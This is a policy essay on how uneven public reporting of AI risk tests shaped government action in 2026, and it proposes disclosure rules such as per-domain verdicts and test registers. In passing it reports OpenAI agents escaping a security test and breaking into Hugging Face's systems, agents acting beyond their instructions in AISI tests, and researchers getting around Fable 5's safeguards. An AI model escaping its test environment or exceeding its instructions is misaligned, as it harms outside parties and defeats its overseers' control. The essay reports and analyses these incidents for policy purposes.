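In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed a 90-day window when they wrote about the leaked draft.

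Much of the order is about defending computers. Trump asked the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and patches, and wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better security tools.

The order has no threshold for biology, chemistry, persuasion or automated AI research, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the program. The closest it comes to addressing autonomy is an instruction to prosecute people who use AI agents to break into computers, which targets criminals, not models that act on their own.

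Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with officials when it made its public announcement, so they didn't have to rely on the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also worked closely with the government while officials developed the approach in the June order. Outsiders can't tell whether the announcement or the private talks had more influence.

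The German National Security Council's decision to found an AI institute also seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, according to the research group LawAI, though a German official has since indicated that the institute will have a broader remit.

### Export controls and an unpublished report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, it received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the letter as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

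The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It turned out that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and their report had reached the government.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious this was. Administration officials told Fox Business that the method gave users the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the method had exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Outsiders would need to see that report to settle the question.

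Distrust may also have contributed. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, while a source close to the company said it had never refused to fix anything. Several sources also told Fox Business that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the June order.

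On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to give officials earlier access to future models and, as Rinehart notes, to tell them about malicious activity.

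The government treated OpenAI similarly but less harshly. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials before launch and, at their request, limited the model to a small group of partners on June 26. By July 8 the government had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress considers these steps the functional equivalent of licensing, under rules the government has kept secret. In both cases the government acted on information it received privately.

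### Break-ins and the Critical verdict

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026). The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency restrictions. Within days of the disclosure, six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Neither bill became law that summer.

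Lawmakers cited the break-in. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER AI Act, told Nextgov/FCW that the break-in could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). But some of this activity had begun earlier. In late June, Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI safety incidents.

In August, AISI reported that agents had acted beyond their instructions during its tests, and it saw this as part of a pattern that included recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Civil Service World, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). That month, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass his bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

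OpenAI published its first Critical rating for cybersecurity on September 3, while Congress was still occupied with July's Hugging Face break-in. The press connected the two. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found two previously unknown flaws during testing. It also mentioned the break-in directly below the headline, although GPT-6 Astra had not been involved.

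About a week later, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI about the break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent chief executive Sam Altman 16 questions. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Altman declined to appear, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

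The Critical verdict was about a more capable model, but the break-in had a victim and a company to hold responsible. At the hearing, Hawley proposed that developers pay for damage their systems cause. The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, a claim that nobody could base on a test score. OpenAI called the case completely without merit.

### Alarming news in biology

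Developers have also published alarming news about biology. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and OpenAI later gave a similar reason before its Critical verdict. Yet the threshold in Trump's order, a year after Anthropic's decision, covered only cyber. Officials may have responded in less visible ways, such as private testing.

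Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, disclosed that for eleven months from May 2025, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on those models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The fault also switched off logging, so Anthropic had no record of dangerous requests apart from the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

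Anthropic then had a model check every message people sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from other people deliberately testing the safeguards, which left 62.

Most news coverage of the Risk Report led with Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment, but The Next Web thought the lapse in the filters was more serious. Anthropic published both in the same document, so secrecy can't explain the difference in coverage. The lapse may have seemed less newsworthy because Anthropic described it deep in a long report, or because the check had left so few suspicious transcripts.

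Four weeks later, on September 10, Anthropic published a report on nine months of misuse, which described cyberattacks, surveillance and propaganda as well as attempts at dangerous biological research. The Associated Press story, which ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), led with biological weapons. In one case, Anthropic's systems had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. The same research could have helped to develop vaccines, so the request wasn't necessarily malicious.

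Anthropic also said that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. This was a significant admission, and it revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

### Persuasion and chemistry

The nearest equivalent for persuasion is in the same misuse report. Anthropic described nine influence campaigns from countries such as Russia, Iran and Turkey, in which groups created hundreds of social media accounts made to look like those of ordinary people. These cases show that propagandists use Claude, but not how many people they persuaded. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, so it has no finding on the subject that could alarm legislators.

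It is hard to say what a comparable event in chemistry would look like. Anthropic's account of the missing filters was in a section on both chemical and biological weapons, but The Next Web's headline mentioned only bioweapons. An alarming chemical result could easily reach the public as a story about biology, and a government's response might be labeled the same way.

### Why governments focused on cyber

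The three main possible explanations for the tilt towards cyber are that developers published more about it, that models improved faster at it, and that people responded to attacks they could already see.

The timing of the White House's reversal suggests that publication moved policy, because the reversal came within weeks of an announcement full of examples outsiders could check. The export controls are evidence against this explanation. The government took that drastic step only three days after the models' release, on the basis of an unpublished Amazon report, so secrecy evidently doesn't prevent action once the information reaches officials. But Amazon's report was also about cyber, and it arrived when Mythos had already alerted officials to the subject. A secret biology report might not have had the same effect.

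Earlier policy on biology is a better test. In October 2023, when developers had published very little about their models' biological abilities, Biden required companies to tell the government about the largest models they were training. The computing threshold for reporting was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden also ordered a framework for screening synthetic DNA purchases, partly because AI could make misuse more likely. The White House science office published the framework in April 2024.

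Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but on May 5 he told officials to revise or replace the DNA screening framework. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections can't have prompted this, because it came 17 days later. The US government was therefore paying special attention to biology when there was little public evidence from AI tests, so missing test results are unlikely to be the main reason the June order focused on cyber.

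Classified briefings could have the same effect, but outsiders rarely learn what officials heard in them. AISI, for example, may have privately told British officials about dangers it has never mentioned on its blog.

How prominently a developer discloses a danger may matter more than how much it publishes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview its own launch, with famous companies as partners, but disclosed the lapse in its biological filters deep in the Risk Report. A developer that announced a biological danger as prominently as Anthropic announced Mythos might get a similar response from governments, even if it withheld every detail of its tests.

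Faster progress could also explain the timing of the June order, since Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits. The flat biology scores of autumn 2026 came too late to influence a decision in June. Earlier progress in biology is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The government's new threshold didn't cover biology, even though fourteen months earlier OpenAI's o3 had reached the virology score that worried experts.

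Officials may reasonably have doubted that a written test was strong evidence about laboratory work, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, gave that doubt some support. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had found flaws in software that the government uses. The effects of publication and progress are almost impossible to separate in this case, because people learned about the jump in ability from Anthropic's announcement.

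Visible attacks best explain what Congress did from July onward, since lawmakers repeatedly cited the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in can't explain what Congress did in June, because it hadn't happened yet. But ordinary hacking was already a familiar problem, and Anthropic estimated in its April announcement that it might cost the world around $500 billion a year. The government also had agencies responsible for hacking and could order practical steps, such as patching software and hiring specialists. Officials have fewer quick remedies for a biological threat, so an equally alarming disclosure about one would have given them less to do.

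The White House and Congress seem to have responded to different kinds of information. The administration had private access to developers and acted partly on findings from them and Amazon, so gaps in system cards probably mattered less to it. Members of Congress mostly cited publicly reported events. They are more likely than the administration to be misled by uneven publication, but their bills and hearings in the summer and autumn of 2026 followed break-ins more closely than test scores.

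## Reporting rules that could correct a skew

In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results for the model. During those weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested it at all, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Google might have run no tests, run them and found nothing alarming, or found something it preferred not to publish. Readers of the 2026 system cards face the same uncertainty about chemistry, and it lasts longer than a few weeks.

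Knowing whether a model was tested can change a reader's estimate a lot. In the earlier example with two equally dangerous domains, a model with no published biology result had a 0.875 probability of being dangerous if its developer had tested it, but only 0.5 if nobody had. So a reporting rule should above all let readers tell "not tested" from "tested and reassuring" and from "tested and withheld". A rule that doesn't do this may still be worth having for other reasons, such as better statistics.

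### Voluntary schemes

The Frontier Model Forum published its reporting tiers in March 2025, after discussions with experts and its member companies. They cover biology tests only.

| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, general method, participants, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
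| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, mainly the developer and sometimes government agencies | Ways to exploit a particular model, training data, private test sets |

Under this scheme, developers would publish most of what a reader needs, including human baselines and a general risk level. But for eight of the 18 items, the Forum says that disclosure depends on the result. Some of its experts want developers to publish more than usual when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the conclusion. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level.

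Reassuring biology results would therefore appear in more detail than alarming ones. This asymmetry is milder than the one in the two-domain example because the risk level would normally still be published. The Forum makes an exception for a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat, which may be too sensitive to publish even in outline. The developer doesn't have to tell the public that such a finding exists, so readers could assume that nobody ran the test.

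STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for much more detail about each test. It was designed partly so that independent reviewers applying it to the same report would mostly reach the same conclusions (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). This consistency would make it valuable in other domains, because reviewers could score a system card's cyber, persuasion and autonomy chapters the same way and measure how uneven the reporting is.

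Much of the template would carry over unchanged because most of its questions apply in any domain. In cyber, the baseline requirement would expose the lack of comparisons with human hackers. A persuasion version would need to ask about the control group and how long the change of opinion lasted. Each new version would also need its own consultation about hazards, since STREAM criteria that experts considered sensitive were adapted or removed.

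*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the STREAM standard with three model reports from the spring of 2025, partly to find out which recommendations developers would struggle to follow. But even an extended STREAM would cover only the tests that a developer chose to report, so a company that ran no persuasion test would not have to disclose that. The simplest remedy would be a cover page that lists all five domains and requires an entry for each, even if the entry is "not tested".

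Governments have developed their own guidance through the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which their AI institutes cooperate. The network reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests by February 2026, according to the US standards agency NIST (2026). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the network's advice that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should explain what a test is for, how it works, which version of the model they tested, how uncertain the result is and whether they have a conflict of interest.

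Following the advice on uncertainty would improve many system cards. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. With such intervals, few of the small changes in biology scores between successive models would look meaningful.

The network would have evaluators withhold three kinds of material: dangerous datasets, methods of getting around safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still describe how they made and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. The network groups dangerous cyber datasets with chemical and biological ones, which could make reporting on the three domains more alike. It also distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public from what they should tell trusted institutions and the developer.

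All this advice covers only tests that an evaluator has decided to report, so AISI could follow every recommendation and still publish no biology score for a named model.

### The law in December 2026

California and New York have passed disclosure laws for the largest developers, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign. The table compares the three.

| Rules | What developers must publish | What goes only to officials | Redactions |
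|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework and, for each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal reasons; developers must describe and justify them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Almost the same as in California | Almost the same, with faster incident reports | Same as in California |
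| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the report on each model, if necessary to assess or reduce risk | A full report on each model | Almost none for officials; the public version can omit sensitive material without listing it |

SB 53 would have prevented the delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it now requires large developers to publish their assessment summaries by the time they release a new model. A system card can serve as the report. But the law lets developers decide what counts as a good assessment. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. Each developer summarizes the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so a test missing from the framework can also be missing from the report.

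The definition of catastrophic risk also affects what readers see. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

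That list omits persuasion. It also omits models that help a human hacker who directs the attack himself, but developers already report on that danger at length. The law therefore does the least to improve reporting on persuasion, the domain with the thinnest reporting. The list includes chemical weapons, but a developer can still cover chemical and biological weapons in a single summary.

California's rule on redactions comes closer to passing the test. A developer that removes information must describe what kind it was and explain the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the original for five years. But developers publish summaries, which necessarily leave things out, so a company that never mentions an alarming result has arguably redacted nothing. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them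 reasonably and in good faith. By Grossman's argument, such a ban is enough only where readers know that the developer has the information.

Developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally. They send a summary to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and the public has no right to see it. Amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from a policy institute, notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A period that long could fall between two quarterly summaries, so even officials may hear late.

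New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its rules on redaction. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

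The more promising difference is that New York's regulator can add reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It might be able to require a separate line for chemistry without new legislation. The negotiations over the act also removed a duty to hire outside auditors.

European officials get far more than the public does in any of these places. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories send the AI Office every test result relevant to the risks they assess, and they can redact only what national security law requires. They include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only the favorable ones. They also explain why they consider the risk acceptable and what foreseeable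 conditions would invalidate that explanation. Listing those conditions is close to stating what result would have changed the verdict, which is the item most often missing from system cards.

The public version is a summary, which signatories publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets, and the Code doesn't require them to describe what they removed, as California does. Ordinary readers therefore can't tell whether a model went untested or its results were withheld, though the AI Office can.

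OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Harmful manipulation is one of the risks signatories must assess, so the AI Office should have some assessment of it for OpenAI's latest models, even though OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework. The Commission has been able to demand information and access to models since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

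### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires developers to publish risk tests. On June 25, 2026, a member of the House introduced a bill that would make them report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later, more ambitious proposals that were under consideration in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York rules would remain in force.

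Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Both would let officials see much more of the withheld results, but readers would learn little from an official's approval unless the regulator also published its reasons.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, but it may matter more to readers. The version introduced in July included model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. A model card requirement would help correct the skew if it listed the domains every card must cover. Without that list, developers would probably keep writing the cards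 they write now.

### A verdict in every domain

A legislature could require every large developer to publish one line for each of the five domains, stating that the model reached the threshold, that it did not, that the developer can't rule it out, or that the developer did not test for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used "can't rule out" for real decisions, so the rule should include that option. Chemistry would need its own line. All five lines should appear together at the front of the system card, because developers' highlights currently begin with cyber.

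In the two-domain example, readers saw an alarming cyber report for 45% of models and an alarming biology report for 15%. If developers had to test every model and publish every verdict, the expected share of models with alarming reports would be 50% in both domains. Readers who ignore missing results, as many people did in the laboratory game, would reach the right answer because no results would be missing.

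The calculation assumes that the tests are perfect. If the biology test caught only 80% of dangerous models and never flagged a safe one, readers would see 40 alarming biology reports and 50 alarming cyber reports for every 100 models. Disclosure rules can't correct that gap, because it comes from the test missing dangerous models.

One objection is that publishing a verdict can itself be an attention hazard. This objection is now much weaker for biology, since OpenAI already rates models as High in biology and Anthropic has said it can no longer call its current models well below the dangerous level. The Frontier Model Forum, which is cautious about biology, would normally let developers publish the overall risk level even after a model crosses a threshold.

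The objection is stronger for chemistry. Developers have said so little about it that a first separate warning would be news and might draw would-be attackers to a field they had neglected. A routine requirement would soften this effect, because a developer that has to fill in five lines for every model is not singling out chemistry. The lines should also stay broad, because a verdict on a particular class of agent might help an attacker choose one, while "Chemistry: reached" gives him very little. In the rare case where even a broad verdict seems dangerous, the law could let a developer tell officials immediately and the public once safeguards are in place.

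### Thresholds that differ

Requiring developers to report verdicts could create a new skew if they set their thresholds at different levels. Suppose cyber and biology are equally dangerous, but 70 of 100 models reach the cyber threshold and only 30 reach the biology threshold because it is set higher. Even if every developer reports honestly, readers will conclude that cyber is the bigger danger. Results are also hard to compare across companies, since OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-2 describe different levels of help.

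Lawmakers could reduce the problem with a shared measure of harm. California's definition already contains one, because its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage apply to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers could state with each verdict whether the model could materially contribute to an incident of that size. The measure would be rough, since an attack that killed 60 people would count the same as a pandemic that killed a million, and a manipulated election might not count at all. But readers would no longer have to guess whether a Critical rating in cyber is worse than a High rating in biology.

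Until there is a shared measure, each verdict should include a sentence explaining what the threshold means in practice. OpenAI's comparison of its High threshold for self-improvement to a mid-career engineering assistant is a good example.

### Tests that companies would rather not run

A rule that makes companies publish their verdicts but accepts "not tested" as an answer has a serious weakness, because it gives them a reason not to run the tests. Suppose developers have a rough idea of how a biology test would turn out, and they skip it for 30 of the 50 dangerous models and 10 of the 50 safe ones. The table compares this case with the original example and with a rule that makes testing compulsory.

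| Biology results for 100 models | Alarming | Reassuring | No result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 15 | 45 | 40, unexplained |
| Compulsory test and verdict | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Compulsory verdict, optional test | 20 | 40 | 40, marked "not tested" |

If testing were optional, readers would see little more than they would with no rule. The rule could also mislead readers, who might easily take "not tested" as no sign of danger. They would then put the probability of danger at 0.5 for each of those 40 models, when it should be 0.75.

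The largest developers should therefore have to run the tests as well as report them. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this, since signatories must assess each named risk. Even then, a company could choose an easy test or make little effort to bring out the model's ability. Readers can tell whether this happened only if the developer publishes the kind of detail listed in STREAM. Outside testers are another check, at least after release, when anyone can try the model with its safeguards on.

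Some evidence suggests that not every developer would avoid testing. OpenAI announced, before any law required it to, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, and it admitted that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement. But nobody had to decide from scratch whether to test for cyber ability, and a good cyber score also helps sales. A developer would be more tempted to avoid a chemistry test, which it may never have run separately and whose results would be hard to use in sales.

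### Registering tests in advance

Medicine has had a related problem. Researchers testing a new treatment measured many outcomes, and if they had not committed to a main outcome beforehand, they could present whichever looked best as the main result. Public registers now record a trial's main outcome before the results are known.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the trials published before 2000, when registration was not yet required, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) published later.

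A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, but registration may not have caused all of it. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance and all of the later ones had, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few other explanations. For instance, the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry funding made no difference to the results.

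The later trials provide the best sign that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Without a registered main outcome, their investigators might have presented some of these trials as successes.

A register for AI would work similarly. Before testing a new model, the developer would list each planned test, its domain and the result that would change the verdict. After release, the developer would mark each test as reported, withheld or dropped, and give a reason. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to set a numerical threshold for CB-2 before it saw the results for Mythos 5.2, or disclose that it had none.

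Developers could get around the register by listing 50 tests and discussing only the best results, so each domain should have one main test, like the main outcome of a clinical trial. They could also list nothing in an awkward domain, so the register would need an entry for all five. Testers often think of new tests after they start working with a model, and the rules should let them add these and record the date. The list would take little time in the hectic weeks before a release if the developer wrote it while the model was still training.

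Some test names would reveal a hazard. In those cases, the developer could give the full list to officials and publish the number of tests in each domain and a cryptographic hash of the list, as Anthropic does for software flaws.

The evidence from medicine applies only partly to AI. A drug company wants its trial to show an effect, while an AI developer usually wants a biology test to show none and may be pleased with a high cyber score. A register would limit selective reporting of favorable results in both cases, but nobody has measured by how much.

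### Logging what is withheld

California and New York already require an explanation of redactions, and Anthropic's Risk Report shows that a developer can provide one voluntarily. A useful log would list each withheld result or passage, with its domain, the reason for withholding it, and whether it bears on the verdict. "Removed for public safety" is probably too vague to help, as were the failed warnings of the 1970s.

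A log would be most useful where some models are untested. In the version of the earlier example with 100 untested models, readers had to give all 140 models without a published biology result the same probability of danger, about 0.61. With a log, they could assign the correct probability to each group: 0.875 to the 40 models with withheld results and 0.5 to the 100 untested models.

If 35 of every 40 withheld results are alarming, readers who see in the log that a result was withheld can infer that it is probably alarming. A developer that withheld the result to avoid attention will not have avoided it, and may leave the next such test out of the log.

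Developers could avoid this by deciding what to withhold before they know the results. A company might announce that it never publishes the detailed findings of expert biology exercises, whether or not they are alarming. Readers could then infer nothing about the result from an entry in the log. OpenAI may already work this way, since it withheld the findings of its two pandemic experts even though their overall verdict was reassuring. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, by contrast, disclosure of eight items depends on the result.

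Such a policy would also withhold some harmless details. That is acceptable for test content, which few readers need, but would not be for verdicts. The log works best when verdicts must be published, because each entry then concerns only the details behind a published verdict.

### Reviewers with clearance

Readers still have to trust that the verdict and the log are accurate. A developer could let a few outsiders see everything under confidentiality rules and publish a summary that the developer can't rewrite. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest precedent.

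Most outside testers have had much less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only put questions to the model and read its output, and they learn little about how the company built or tested it. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. With full access, they can also retrain the model and get comprehensive information about it.

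More access can correct errors in both directions. Testers are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and with more time they can repeat a test that exaggerated one. But secrets could leak, a tester could misuse a model that has no safeguards, and helping the testers takes up the company's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have workable answers, such as screening reviewers, having them read documents on site and giving them accounts that expire.

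To correct a skew, the reviewers would have to state in the published summary not only whether the model seems safe, but also which of the five domains the developer tested and whether any withheld result contradicts a public verdict. A reader who trusts the reviewers could then tell all three kinds of silence apart without seeing anything hazardous.

Trust in external auditors depends on who hires them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may hesitate to write a harsh summary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government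 would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

A government reviewer has a different weakness, since officials may not publish their conclusions. When the White House finalized its cyber tests for frontier models, it did not disclose how it would run them or share the results, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. Any law that creates such a reviewer should therefore require a public summary by a set deadline. The bird flu dispute, in which no agency was willing to pass on the missing details, shows the risk of leaving these arrangements until later.

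### Releasing results later

Some information is dangerous only for a while, so the Frontier Model Forum would let developers share a model's vulnerabilities more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. SecureBio's report on the weak safeguard in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra roughly followed this pattern, since OpenAI had supplied a repaired version before the report came out.

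Delayed publication suits software flaws, faults in safeguards and much of the commercial information about automated research. A fixed release date would be reckless for a method of making a biological or chemical weapon. Reviewers could instead decide every few years whether the method still needs to be secret.

A 12-month delay is a long time to wait for evidence about AI. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would grow nearly sixfold before the delay ended. Readers would learn little about the model they were using, because the results would describe an obsolete one. A developer that wanted to hide bad news could also use the delay to hold back a result until a newer model had replaced the one tested.

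The developer may therefore delay the details, but should not delay the verdict beyond the short wait for safeguards described above. It should also announce at the start when the details will be released. Readers would learn from a line such as "biology: threshold not reached; safeguard findings due in June 2027" that a test took place, how it turned out and when they can check part of the evidence. If the findings are not published by the end of that month, readers will know which company to ask about them.
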